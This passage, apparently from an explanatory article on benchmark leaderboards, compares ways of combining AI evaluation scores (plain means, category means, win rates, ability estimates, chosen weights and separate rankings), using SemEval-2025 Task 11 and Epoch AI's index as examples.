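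| Model A | 60 | 50 | 70 | 40 | 55.0 | 54.0 |
| Model B | 45 | 65 | 60 | 46 | 54.0 | 56.2 |

The company replaces tests and changes weights between versions, so a score of 55 in one version doesn't mean the same as a 55 in another. Epoch AI keeps old and new benchmarks in the same fit for its index, so it can compare leads that are years apart. GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year after March 2023, while the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

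### F1 and Pearson in separate rankings

Organisers can also keep F1 and Pearson scores separate. *SemEval-2025 Task 11* (Muhammad, Ousidhoum et al., 2025) describes a competition on recognising emotions in text in more than 30 languages. In Track A, teams predicted which of six emotions a text expresses, and the organisers scored them with macro-F1. In Track B, teams predicted how strong each emotion is on a scale from 0 to 3, and the organisers used Pearson correlation. Track C was like Track A, but teams couldn't use training data in the test language.

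Each track has its own results table, with a separate ranking for each language. In Track A, for example, the team Pai came first in 20 of the 28 languages. Although the tracks concern the same six emotions, keeping their results separate avoids having to decide how many points of F1 a point of correlation is worth.

Separate rankings also suit teams that enter only part of a competition. The results list 87 teams for Track A and 38 for Track B, so a combined ranking would have covered at most 38 teams unless the organisers had a rule for missing scores. But with separate rankings the competition has no overall winner, and a reader who wants one system for both detecting emotions and rating their strength has to weigh the two results.

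### The methods compared

The next table compares the methods. A "no" in the third column assumes that the tests, metrics and weights stay fixed.

| Method | What must be comparable | Can a new system reorder two others? | Missing results | What a reader can recompute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean (HELM since 2025) | a point on every task | no | the organiser must exclude the system or compare means over different tasks | the total, from the task scores |
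| Mean by category (BLURB, Brown and colleagues) | a point on every task within a category, and a point in every category | no | same as for the plain mean | the total, and totals with other categories |
| Mean adjusted for guessing (second Open LLM Leaderboard) | a point of the range above guessing | no | same as for the plain mean | the total, from raw scores and guessing rates |
| Mean win rate or Borda count (HELM Lite, MTEB) | one place on every task | yes | the organiser needs a rule for the missing rank | the total, but only with every listed system's scores |
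| Ability estimate (ECI) | performance on all benchmarks as a sign of one ability | yes, if they are nearly equal | the fit uses the available scores, with a minimum of four | the index, by refitting all the data |
| Chosen weights (Artificial Analysis) | a point in every category, at the stated weights | no | the company runs the tests itself | the total, and totals with other weights |
| Separate rankings (SemEval-2025 Task 11) | nothing across tracks | no | a team is absent only from the tracks it skipped | each ranking, from the published scores |
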